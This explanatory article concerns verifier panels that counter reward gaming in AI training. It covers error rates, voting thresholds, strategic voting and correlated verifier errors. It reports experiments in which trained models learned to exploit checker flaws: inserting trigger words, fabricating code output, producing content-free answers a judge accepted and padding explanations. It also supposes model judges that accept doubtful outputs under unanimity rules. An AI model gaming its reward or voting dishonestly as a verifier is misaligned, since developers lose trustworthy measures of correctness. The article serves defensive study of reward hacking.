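# Panels of Independent Verifiers Against Reward Gaming: Unanimity, Abstention and Shared Errors

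## Why a single verifier gets gamed

A verifier accepts, rejects or scores outputs. It can be a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a hand-written rule, a language model acting as judge, or a person. Developers of AI systems use verifiers to train models, to pick one answer out of many candidates and to grade evaluations. Each use involves an optimiser, a process that searches for outputs with high scores. The optimiser can be reinforcement learning, which shifts a model's parameters towards outputs that earned reward; best-of-K sampling, which draws K outputs and keeps the top scorer; or evolutionary search, which varies good candidates and scores them again. The verifier only approximates the target, which is what the designer wants. For example, the designer may want code that works, but the verifier can check only that certain tests pass. Reward gaming, or reward hacking, occurs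 when the optimiser raises the verifier's score without serving the target. One remedy is a verifier panel, in which two or more verifiers judge the same output and it counts as a success only if enough of them accept it.

Verifiers make two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, the verifier passes a wrong output, such as a program that satisfies every test but fails on inputs the tests omit. In a false rejection, it turns away a correct output, as when a checker that compares strings refuses "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. False acceptances bear more directly on gaming because they let the optimiser collect full reward without solving the task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on probing verifiers for such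 errors before training, points out that the optimiser can find them through repeated reward feedback, without seeing the verifier's source code.

### What selection does to an error rate

Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 attempts at programming tasks and 200 are correct. A test suite with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5% passes 190 of the correct attempts and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. About 30% of the 270 passing attempts, the only ones anyone will look at, are therefore wrong. That share is higher than the 10% false acceptance rate because wrong attempts outnumber correct ones four to one.

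Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that drawing new solutions until one passes the tests cannot lower the probability that an accepted solution is wrong. On a task that the agent cannot solve at all, more attempts raise the chance of accepting a wrong solution. If each wrong attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, a wrong solution would be accepted within twenty attempts 88% of the time. They also found that weaker models had higher false acceptance rates on the same two sets of coding tests, so a verifier's rate depends on the source of the outputs and does not carry over to another source.

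Training goes further than resampling, since it changes the source. In group-relative reinforcement learning the model produces several outputs for one prompt, the verifier scores each, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's mean. The result is the output's advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the output's reward, μ the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at one task and the test suite accepts two. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected attempt about −0.6. The update makes outputs like the accepted pair more probable. If one of the pair is a false acceptance, it receives the same +1.7 as the correct one. And if the suite accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

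The objective therefore contains total acceptance and nothing about its composition. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this goes wrong. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on automatic checks.) Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and assume for simplicity that it rejects nothing correct. Correct outputs then make up p(1 − q) of the total, and this falls while reward rises whenever

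p · (dq/dt) > (1 − q) · (dp/dt),

that is, whenever the drift of accepted outputs towards wrong ones costs more correctness than the growth in acceptance brings. In the coding example p starts at 0.27 and q at 0.30. If training lifts p to 0.50 and q to 0.70, the reward has nearly doubled while the number of correct accepted attempts has dropped from 190 to 150. The training log would show only the first of these changes, and Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of such a log can reveal the second without outside information about correctness.

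The rates that developers publish for their verifiers mostly come from a fixed set of outputs. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, notes that an agreement rate holds only for a verifier that nobody has optimised against, and that under optimisation the reported gain becomes an overestimate. Less is known about how far the rates move in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites one verifier that works without a reference answer and whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers grew stronger. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning.

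### Errors that an optimiser can and cannot use

Some papers on imperfect verifiers report that training tolerates a great deal of error, while others report that error ruins it. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of this apparent conflict arises because the studies examined different kinds of error.

An error is random if, given whether the output is correct, it is independent of everything else about the prompt and the output. If a and b are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, a wrong output earns a on average and a correct one 1 − b, so the difference that drives learning shrinks from 1 to

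J = 1 − a − b.

For the test suite in the example, J is 0.85. In theory, a model learns more slowly while J is positive, stops learning when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. The experiments in the survey broadly agree. When experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, one 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But tolerance for flipped rewards varies. A Llama model collapsed at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4, and under a fixed training budget with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

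Other errors are systematic, meaning that they follow from some property of the prompt or the output. The model cannot bring about many of these, such as a wrong entry in an answer key. Gupta and Joshi find that such errors reduce accuracy gradually or have a bounded effect. Wrong reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up a tenth of the key and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. In another study, incomplete test suites for short Python programs inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out problems, and the wrong code they let through did not become more common over 800 training steps. Systematic false rejections mostly slow training, since a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them.

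The remaining errors are exploitable ones, false acceptances that the optimiser can learn to trigger at will. With these errors, the survey finds plateaus, in which the true score stalls while the reward climbs, and collapses, in which the true score falls. Against one model judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

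### Planting errors in a perfect verifier

The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from a controlled experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used a task that can be checked exactly, adding three to six decimal numbers, and added errors to the checker. Some errors flipped its verdict at random, while others followed a rule, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word. They then trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps against each faulty checker, and tracked their true accuracy with the exact one. The table shows the percentage of new questions that the trained models answered correctly on a single attempt (pass@1).

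| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

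Qwen lost about three points when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but it lost everything when the checker had one bad keyword. The transcripts show why the two keywords did very different damage. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the front and went on doing sums, mostly correctly. Once nearly every answer earned reward, the answers within a group no longer differed in reward, so the models had nothing to learn from and stopped improving. With "python", the models wrote a snippet of code and then made up its output, so each reward reinforced a habit that produces wrong sums.

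Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, computed from the exact checker, of the outputs that contain the trigger. It is positive if the trigger tends to accompany correct answers and negative if it tends to accompany wrong ones. They repeated the experiment on OLMo with dozens of three-word triggers and found that the outcome depended on conditional advantage and on how often the phrase occurred before training. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of initial outputs and the second in 5.9%. Training with the first as the trigger ended at a true score of 0.02, and with the second at 0.89, close to clean training. The checker's overall error rate would not have predicted this. In a further test, they halved the range of wrong sums that the checker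 accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. The checker then made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse.

Whether an error is exploitable thus depends on the model as well as the verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word "python" in training, and it was not harmed by the flaw that had destroyed the base model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) saw the same in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, with biases they planted in a model judge. Their policy exploited six of the eight biases, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478, but never exploited the other two. They attribute this to the rarity of the behaviour those two biases favoured. The policy might have exploited them in a longer run.

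In another variant that matters for panels, the "python" trigger fired only some of the time. When it fired 80% of the time, training was delayed for a long time but did not collapse completely, and when it fired 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that quantity comes from the exact checker and does not depend on how often the trigger fires. The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. At 50%, a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average and a correct answer earns 1, so the shortcut earns less than solving the sums once the model can solve more than half of them. This explanation is still incomplete, because only about a fifth of the answers were correct at the start, when the shortcut should have earned more.

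Egashira and colleagues also tried substituting the exact checker, a trusted oracle, at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. With the trigger that caused collapse, occasional use only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the oracle on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers. The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but all of these results come from one arithmetic task with errors that the experimenters chose.

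The damage may be easier to foresee than they concluded. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain access-control decisions, a task in which a program can compute exactly which facts a decision rests on. One faulty verifier rewarded explanations for citing enough facts and ignored superfluous ones. The model learned to cite eight facts where three would do. The verifier's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. An audit before training measured how often each verifier gave the worse of two explanations a higher score and whether its errors tended to be too generous. Combined with a short pilot run, the audit predicted the type of failure but not the size of the damage. It also relied on an exact answer, which most designers lack.

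### A judge that got better and then failed

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran into an error that nobody had planted, which they describe in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a two-stage verifier, in which rules checked each answer first and a small language model rechecked whatever the rules rejected. They fine-tuned the small model, which made it a better verifier by any ordinary evaluation. On a fixed set of hard cases, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers that it recognised rose from 49% to 62%.

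After about 450 training iterations, the reward from the improved judge jumped, with no matching gain in the reward from GPT-4o, a stronger model that Huang and colleagues used as a reference. The policy had learned to produce certain outputs that the judge accepted even though they had no mathematical content. Accuracy on the benchmarks dropped and training eventually collapsed. The run with the original, less accurate judge did not break down this way.

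### From one verifier to a panel

A better verifier reduces gaming but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three frontier models from different developers re-grade the results. Of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly credited, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

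Those re-markers are a panel, used after training to measure gaming. A panel can also decide the reward during training. If an attempt earns reward only when every verifier accepts it, exploiting a flaw in one verifier earns nothing unless the others share that flaw. An attempt that exploits a gap in one test suite but fails another scores the same as any other failure, and a group-relative update makes it less likely in future, even if nobody has found or repaired the gap. The "python" trigger that fired half the time is indirect evidence for this reasoning, since the flaw was still in the checker and exploiting it just earned less reward.

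To see how much such a panel helps, suppose the coding agent from above makes 1,000 attempts, 200 of them correct, and three verifiers now judge each one: the original test suite, a second suite written by different people, and a model judge that reads the code. Each verifier has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%, so alone it would accept 80 wrong attempts and reject 10 correct ones. These rates are assumptions, but their order of magnitude is realistic. The weak judge used by Mahmoud and colleagues wrongly marked a medical criterion as met in 10.3% of all its judgements and wrongly marked one as unmet in 6.8%, measured on answers from a model that had not yet trained against it.

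## How many verifiers must agree

The effect of a voting rule is easiest to compute when the verifiers err independently, meaning that, once it is settled whether an output is correct, one verifier's verdict gives no information about another's. Under a k-of-n rule the panel accepts an output if at least k of its n verifiers accept it. If each verifier accepts a certain kind of output with probability x, the panel accepts it with probability

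A(k, n, x) = Σ C(n, j) · x^j · (1 − x)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose the j verifiers that accept. For wrong outputs x is the false acceptance rate a, and for correct outputs it is 1 − b, where b is the false rejection rate. Under unanimity k equals n and only one term of the sum remains, so the panel accepts a share aⁿ of wrong outputs and a share (1 − b)ⁿ of correct ones. With three verifiers at the assumed rates, false acceptances fall from 10% to 0.1%. The same multiplication lowers the share of correct outputs that pass from 95% to about 86%.

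The table applies each rule to the coding agent's 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are correct.

| Rule | Correct attempts accepted | Correct attempts rejected | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 190 | 10 | 80 | 30% |
| At least one of three | 200 | 0 | 217 | 52% |
| At least two of three | 199 | 1 | 22 | 10% |
| All three | 171 | 29 | 1 | 0.5% |

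A majority vote accepts fewer wrong attempts than a single verifier and rejects fewer correct ones. Unanimity removes nearly all of the wrong attempts that the majority still accepts, but it also rejects 27 correct attempts that the majority would have accepted, for a total of about one correct attempt in seven. The difference between the rules widens when the agent can try again. If it cannot solve a task, the chance that a wrong solution is accepted within twenty attempts is 88% with one verifier, 43% with a majority of three and 2% with unanimity.

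Adding members to a unanimous panel soon does more harm than good. A panel of three already accepts fewer than one wrong attempt, and the number of correct attempts accepted falls to 155 with five verifiers and 120 with ten. A panel of five that tolerates one dissenter accepts about 195 correct attempts and 0.4 wrong ones, which is better than the unanimous panel of three on both counts. A designer who can add two more independent verifiers should therefore usually loosen the rule somewhat as well.

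### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists have studied the same trade-off in how organisations choose projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging people who sometimes approve bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a hierarchy, each level passes the projects it approves up to the next, so a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. This is the unanimity rule. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it, which is the rule of one approval out of n. In the table, the polyarchy of three rejects almost no correct work, while the hierarchy accepts almost no wrong work.

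Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which every member evaluates every project and k approvals suffice. A committee that requires unanimity accepts the same projects as a hierarchy, but the hierarchy can need far fewer evaluations because its upper levels evaluate only what the lower ones accept. In the coding example, three verifiers that each judge all 1,000 attempts give 3,000 verdicts. In sequence, the second verifier judges 270 attempts and the third about 189, for a total of fewer than 1,500 verdicts. It generally saves money to run a cheap test suite before an expensive model judge. However, the designer no longer learns whether later verifiers would have accepted an attempt that the first one rejected, and so cannot distinguish a disagreement from a unanimous rejection.

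The 1988 model holds each member's error rates fixed whatever the voting rule, but many verifiers can be adjusted. Lowering the passing mark of a model judge that scores work from 0 to 1 makes it accept more work, both correct and incorrect. A unanimous panel can therefore accept some correct work it would otherwise reject if the designer lowers each member's passing mark. Sah and Stiglitz already used such a mark in their 1986 comparison, where raising it makes a member less likely to accept a bad project and more likely to reject a good one.

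### Deriving the best threshold

How strict a panel should be depends on the relative harm of its two errors and on how often each can occur. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine these into one number:

κ = (share of wrong outputs × cost of a false acceptance) / (share of correct outputs × cost of a false rejection).

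The expected loss of a k-of-n rule, in units of the cost of rejecting all the correct outputs, is then

R(k) = [1 − A(k, n, 1 − b)] + κ · A(k, n, a).

Suppose the designer raises the threshold from k to k + 1. The only outputs affected are those with exactly k approvals, which the panel used to accept and now rejects. The change pays if the wrong outputs in this group, weighted by κ, outweigh the correct ones. When the two probabilities are divided, the factor C(n, j) cancels and leaves the likelihood ratio

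L(k) = [(1 − b)/a]^k · [b/(1 − a)]^(n − k),

which measures how much more often a correct output than a wrong one gets exactly k approvals. The designer should go on raising the threshold while L(k) is below κ and stop at the first k where it is not.

At the example's rates, each approval multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by 9.5, and each rejection divides them by 18. For a panel of three, L(1) is 0.03 and L(2) is 5.0, so one approval should suffice if κ is below 0.03, a majority is best between 0.03 and 5.0, and unanimity is best above 5.0. Since the agent produces four wrong attempts for every correct one, κ is four times the ratio of the harm from a false acceptance to the harm from a false rejection. Unanimity is therefore best when a false acceptance does more than about 1.25 times as much harm as a false rejection. The counts in the table give the same threshold, because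 moving from a majority to unanimity rejects 27 more correct attempts and 21.6 more wrong ones, a ratio of 1.25.

The best threshold depends as much on the share of bad outputs as on the relative harm of the two kinds of error. If half the attempts were correct, requiring unanimity would be best only if a false acceptance did more than five times as much harm as a false rejection. If one in twenty were correct, unanimity would be best even if a false acceptance did only 0.3 times as much harm. A threshold that suits a weak model at the start of training may therefore be too strict once the model improves.

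The best number of approvals depends on the size of the panel. With five verifiers, four approvals are best when a false acceptance is between 0.66 and 113 times as harmful as a false rejection, and unanimity is best only above that range. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of approvals rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. It rises by 0.5 per added member if members make both errors equally often, and by more if they accept bad projects more often than they reject good ones. The formula for L gives 0.56 per added member at the example's error rates. Sah and Stiglitz also find that a simple majority is best when the two error rates are equal and an unscreened project is worth nothing on average (κ = 1).

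On this arithmetic, unanimity looks like a rule for small panels where false acceptances do serious harm. The case for it is weaker still if the designer is training a model and every error is random. Learning then depends on J = 1 − a − b, computed with the panel's error rates. J is 0.85 for one verifier, 0.96 for a majority of three and 0.86 for unanimity, so the model learns hardly any faster under unanimity than with a single verifier. Exploitable errors can justify unanimity despite the correct work it rejects. To earn reward from a wrong output under a k-of-n rule, the optimiser has to trigger false acceptances in k verifiers at once, which is two of the three under a majority and all three under unanimity. The error rates the designer measured before training do not include this difference.

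Li and Hai tested whether choosing the threshold according to the loss from each kind of error helps in practice. They collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 language models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing short programs and telling true answers from common misconceptions. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items, chose thresholds for panels of three to nine members at values of κ from 0.25 to 4, and measured the loss on the other half. The majority rule had a loss of 60.25 on their scale, and thresholds chosen as if errors were independent reduced it to 52.50. Allowing for correlated errors changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but lowered the loss only a little further, to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from taking account of the loss from each kind of error, which needs no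 model of correlation. The models gave one-word verdicts with extended reasoning switched off, and nothing was being optimised to win their approval.

The costs are often the hardest input to supply. Li and Hai point out that the loss for each threshold is linear in κ, so a designer can calculate the range of κ over which a threshold is best and need only judge whether κ plausibly lies within it. They also prove that the best threshold never falls as κ rises, whether or not the errors are independent.

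### When verifiers give scores

Many verifiers return a number instead of a verdict, and an optimiser can use the combined number directly as a reward. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of one output, all on the same scale. Three common ways to combine them are:

- the mean, (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n;
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the scores;
- the penalised mean, which is the mean minus λ times the standard deviation of the scores, where the designer chooses λ to set the price of disagreement.

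Taking the minimum score corresponds to requiring unanimity, because the minimum reaches a passing mark t exactly when every score does. More generally, the k-th highest score reaches t exactly when at least k verifiers score the output at t or above, so in a panel of three the middle score corresponds to a majority vote. The mean corresponds to no such rule, since a very high score from one verifier can make up for a low one from another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have a higher mean than three scores of 0.6, but a much lower minimum.

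The difference is clearest when verifiers score 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The next table shows the reward for each possible vote of three verifiers, with λ set to 1 in the penalised mean.

| Verifiers that accept | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward is the mean of the three verifiers' scores, an optimiser gets a third of the full reward for each verifier it fools, whereas if the reward is the minimum score, it gets nothing until it fools all three. The minimum protects the target better, but it also gives no credit for an honest attempt that satisfies two verifiers and narrowly fails the third.

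The penalised mean is never higher than the mean, but it can fall below the minimum. With λ at 1, an output that one verifier accepts gets a lower reward than an output that all three reject. The same can happen among good outputs. If all three scores are 0.6 and one rises to 1.0, the penalised mean falls from 0.60 to 0.54. Keeping λ small or using the minimum prevents the reward from falling when a score rises. The minimum depends most on the verifiers having comparable scales, since a verifier that consistently gives low scores will determine nearly every reward.

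### Jurors who vote strategically

So far we have assumed that each verifier reports its own finding. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, question this assumption for juries. In their model, jurors take the voting rule into account when they vote, so requiring them all to agree can lead to more innocent defendants being convicted, and more guilty ones acquitted, than a looser rule would.

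When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote decides the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt can reason that, if their vote matters, everyone else found the evidence convincing, and that one doubt is weak evidence against so many. The juror then votes to convict anyway. But if all jurors reason this way, their agreement is weaker evidence of guilt than it appears.

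The coding example shows the size of the effect if acceptance takes the place of conviction and a wrong attempt takes the place of an innocent defendant. Suppose five verifiers must agree unanimously, both kinds of error are equally bad, and one verifier finds a fault in an attempt. If the other four vote by their own findings and all accept, the odds are 113 to 1 that the attempt is correct, even counting the fault. A verifier whose only aim is a correct panel decision should therefore accept it. But if every verifier always did this, their agreement would give no information about the attempt. In equilibrium, where no verifier gains by changing its behaviour alone, each accepts about 26% of the attempts in which it has found a fault. The panel then passes about three wrong attempts and 166 correct ones, whereas it would pass almost no wrong attempts if its members voted by their findings.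 Requiring only four of the five to accept gives no member a reason to vote against its findings. The panel then passes 0.4 wrong attempts and 195 correct ones, which is better on both counts than unanimity with strategic voting. Under unanimity, a larger panel of twelve strategic members passes more wrong attempts, about six.

In the panel of three, the same reasoning raises the number of wrong acceptances only from 0.8 to 1.1. It has no effect once a false acceptance is more than 1.25 times as bad as a false rejection, because a verifier that finds a fault should then block the attempt regardless of the others' verdicts. Unanimity also becomes the best rule at this ratio, so a member that weighs the errors as the designer does has reason to override its own finding only where unanimity is too strict. The risk to a well-chosen rule comes from members that weigh the errors differently, such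 as judges that give false rejections more weight than the designer does.

The key assumption in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model is that voters care about the group's decision rather than whether their own vote is right, know the voting rule, and have some idea of how reliable the others are. Coughlan replies in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that the model also leaves out two features of real trials: jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal. When a mistrial is possible, a doubting juror's vote to convict may prevent a unanimous acquittal as well as complete a unanimous conviction, which gives jurors more reason to vote for what they believe. A panel that leaves contested results uncounted is closer to this jury than to the one Feddersen and Pesendorfer modelled.

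A test suite or a proof checker cannot vote strategically, and a model judge that sees only one output and a question about its correctness has no basis for doing so. Strategic voting becomes plausible when the prompt tells the judge that an output passes only if every judge accepts it. The judge might then accept a doubtful case, reasoning that the others will catch any real fault. Training could have a similar effect without any explicit reasoning. If developers reward all the judges for the correctness of the panel's joint decision, a judge's verdict affects its reward only on outputs that all the others accept, which is the juror's situation in the voting model. Both cases extrapolate from the theory, but a designer can easily check the first by giving the judge the same known wrong outputs with and without a description of the voting rule and comparing its false acceptance rates. The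 designer can also leave the rule out of the prompt, which has no downside.

### Three checks by one model

A designer who cannot settle on a threshold can report results under several. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, which addresses a dispute about whether such training improves a model's reasoning. Earlier work had found that a base model catches up with its trained version if both get enough attempts at each problem. Wen and colleagues suspected that the base model often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so they counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter model check the reasoning of each attempt three times and computed every result under three rules: all-correct (all three checks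 must pass), majority-correct (at least two) and any-correct (at least one).

On two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model kept its lead at every number of attempts up to 1,024, and it scored well even under the all-correct rule. The difference was small on easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on one set that included many physics problems. Even under a strict rule, a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, as in the coding example, would give a 64% chance of at least one false success in 1,024 faulty attempts. Since the untrained model produced more of the faulty reasoning, such errors would tend to shrink the trained model's lead rather than create it.

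Wen and colleagues justify the three rules with the formulas for independent checks, under which the all-correct rule cubes the false acceptance rate and the any-correct rule cubes the false rejection rate. They also report that at least one rule gave the right verdict on every difficult case they examined by hand, but this is informative only about cases where all three checks agreed. When the checks disagree, the all-correct rule rejects and the any-correct rule accepts, so one of them must be right. When the checks agree, they can still be wrong, because three runs of one model can easily make the same mistake. In Li and Hai's data, a majority vote over three samples from the same model lowered the average loss by only 0.001.

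## Measuring the errors that verifiers share

The unanimous panel of three in the coding example accepts only 0.1% of wrong attempts if its members err independently. Suppose instead that they have one blind spot in common. Of the agent's wrong attempts, 3% fail only on a kind of input that both test suites omit and the model judge overlooks, so all three verifiers accept them. Outside the blind spot the errors are independent, and each verifier's total false acceptance rate is still 10%. If h is the share of wrong attempts in the blind spot and a the total rate, each verifier accepts the other wrong attempts at the rate

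c = (a − h) / (1 − h),

which is 7.2% here. The joint false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that every verifier on a panel of n accepts, is then

h + (1 − h) · cⁿ.

This comes to 3.04% for three verifiers, or 24.3 of the 800 wrong attempts, compared with 0.8 in the calculation that assumed independent errors. Adding a fourth verifier with the same blind spot lowers the number to 24.0, and adding more of them cannot bring it below 24.

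Testing the verifiers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each still accepts 80 wrong attempts. But the share of the panel's acceptances that are wrong has risen from 0.5% to 12%. If the agent cannot solve a task, and each attempt has the same 3% chance of landing in the blind spot, the chance that the unanimous panel accepts a wrong solution within twenty attempts rises from 2% to 46%.

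The blind spot also changes the choice of voting rule. A majority of the three now accepts 36 wrong attempts instead of 22. Moving from a majority to unanimity still rejects 27 more correct attempts but now only 11 more wrong ones, because both rules accept every wrong attempt in the blind spot. Unanimity is therefore best only if a false acceptance does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a false rejection, compared with 1.25 times if the verifiers' errors were independent.

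### Effective votes

The usual summary of shared error is the number of effective votes, which comes from survey statistics. Averaging several votes reduces random error, but less so if the votes tend to be wrong together. If the errors of every pair of verifiers have correlation r, the average of n votes has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single vote. The average of m independent votes has 1/m times that variance. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

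effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r).

The number of effective votes falls from the full size of the panel when r is 0 to one when r is 1. If r is above 0, it never exceeds 1/r, however many verifiers the designer adds. In the blind-spot example, each pair of verifiers jointly accepts 3.5% of wrong attempts, compared with 1% if they were independent. The correlation on wrong attempts is therefore (0.035 − 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.28, so the three verifiers supply 1.9 effective votes.

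Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine language models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already chosen a label, and Kohli took the most common label as the right answer. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

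Kohli then simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but made errors independently given an item's label and difficulty. A majority vote of the simulated judges was right on 94% of items. A majority vote of the real judges was right on 72.0%, 0.2 percentage points better than the best single judge. On the 319 items where all nine real judges gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent.

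Adding judges would hardly have helped, because the five judges already supplied 1.96 effective votes, and at a correlation of 0.39 no panel could supply more than 2.6, however large. The stable methods that Kohli tried for combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94.

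Ambiguity cannot fully explain these shared errors, though many of the sentence pairs may be ambiguous and some of the errors may only be readings that differ from the majority's. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

The 28 models in the voting experiment by Li and Hai also shared many errors. When one model was asked the same question several times, its answers were nearly the same, with a median correlation between runs of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Between openly available models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on correct outputs and 0.60 on wrong ones. These are latent correlations, which are not comparable with Kohli's figure. A latent correlation is the correlation between hidden scores that are assumed to determine the verifiers' verdicts. Each score combines a part common to all verifiers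 with a part of the verifier's own, and the verifier accepts when the score passes a cut-off. For verifiers with a 10% false acceptance rate, a latent correlation of 0.60 corresponds to an ordinary correlation between errors of about 0.32. Three such verifiers would all accept 2.2% of wrong attempts, which is much closer to the blind-spot example than to the independent one.

Allowing for these correlations improved the choice of threshold only slightly, but it improved predictions of the committee's performance more. The model that included them explained 97% of the variation in loss on held-out items, compared with 84% for the model that assumed independence. A designer who ignores shared errors may therefore choose a reasonable threshold but greatly overestimate how well the panel will perform.

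### What correlation leaves out

The number of effective votes describes the noise in an average, but panels with the same number can differ in how often every member errs at once, which is the only way a panel requiring unanimity can accept a wrong attempt. The table shows how many of the 800 wrong attempts every member accepts under three assumptions. In all three, each verifier has a false acceptance rate of 10%. In the column headed "common factor", errors follow the hidden-score model, with the latent correlation set to 0.54 so that each pair of verifiers has an error correlation of 0.28, as in the blind-spot example.

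| Verifiers | Effective votes at r = 0.28 | Independent errors | Common factor | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 8 | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 24 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 9 | 24 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

With ten verifiers, the joint errors in the last two columns differ by a factor of twelve, even though the individual error rates, pairwise correlations and effective votes are identical. The common factor makes some wrong attempts harder to catch, but each added verifier still has some chance of catching them, whereas no verifier can catch a wrong attempt in the blind spot.

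Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for panels of three or more, the individual error rates and all the pairwise correlations together do not determine how often all members err at once. Suppose that each of three verifiers accepts 80 wrong attempts and that each pair has 28 of these in common. If the third verifier always rejects the 28 that the other two share, each verifier accepts a different 28 attempts with each of the other two and 24 alone, and the panel jointly accepts none. If all three accept the same 28, each accepts 52 more alone, and the panel jointly accepts 28. Every joint total from 0 to 28 fits the same correlations. Pairwise data do provide an upper limit, since the whole panel cannot jointly accept more wrong attempts than the pair with the fewest in common.

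Chen also measured joint failure among 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A common-factor model fitted to the average latent correlation predicted 2.1%, and fitting every pairwise correlation separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%. When Chen drew smaller groups of models at random, the ratio of observed to predicted joint failures rose from 1.0 for two models to a median of 2.5 for all 67. A blind spot would produce this pattern, and Chen explains the excess with the same mixture of shared and independent errors used in the coding example.

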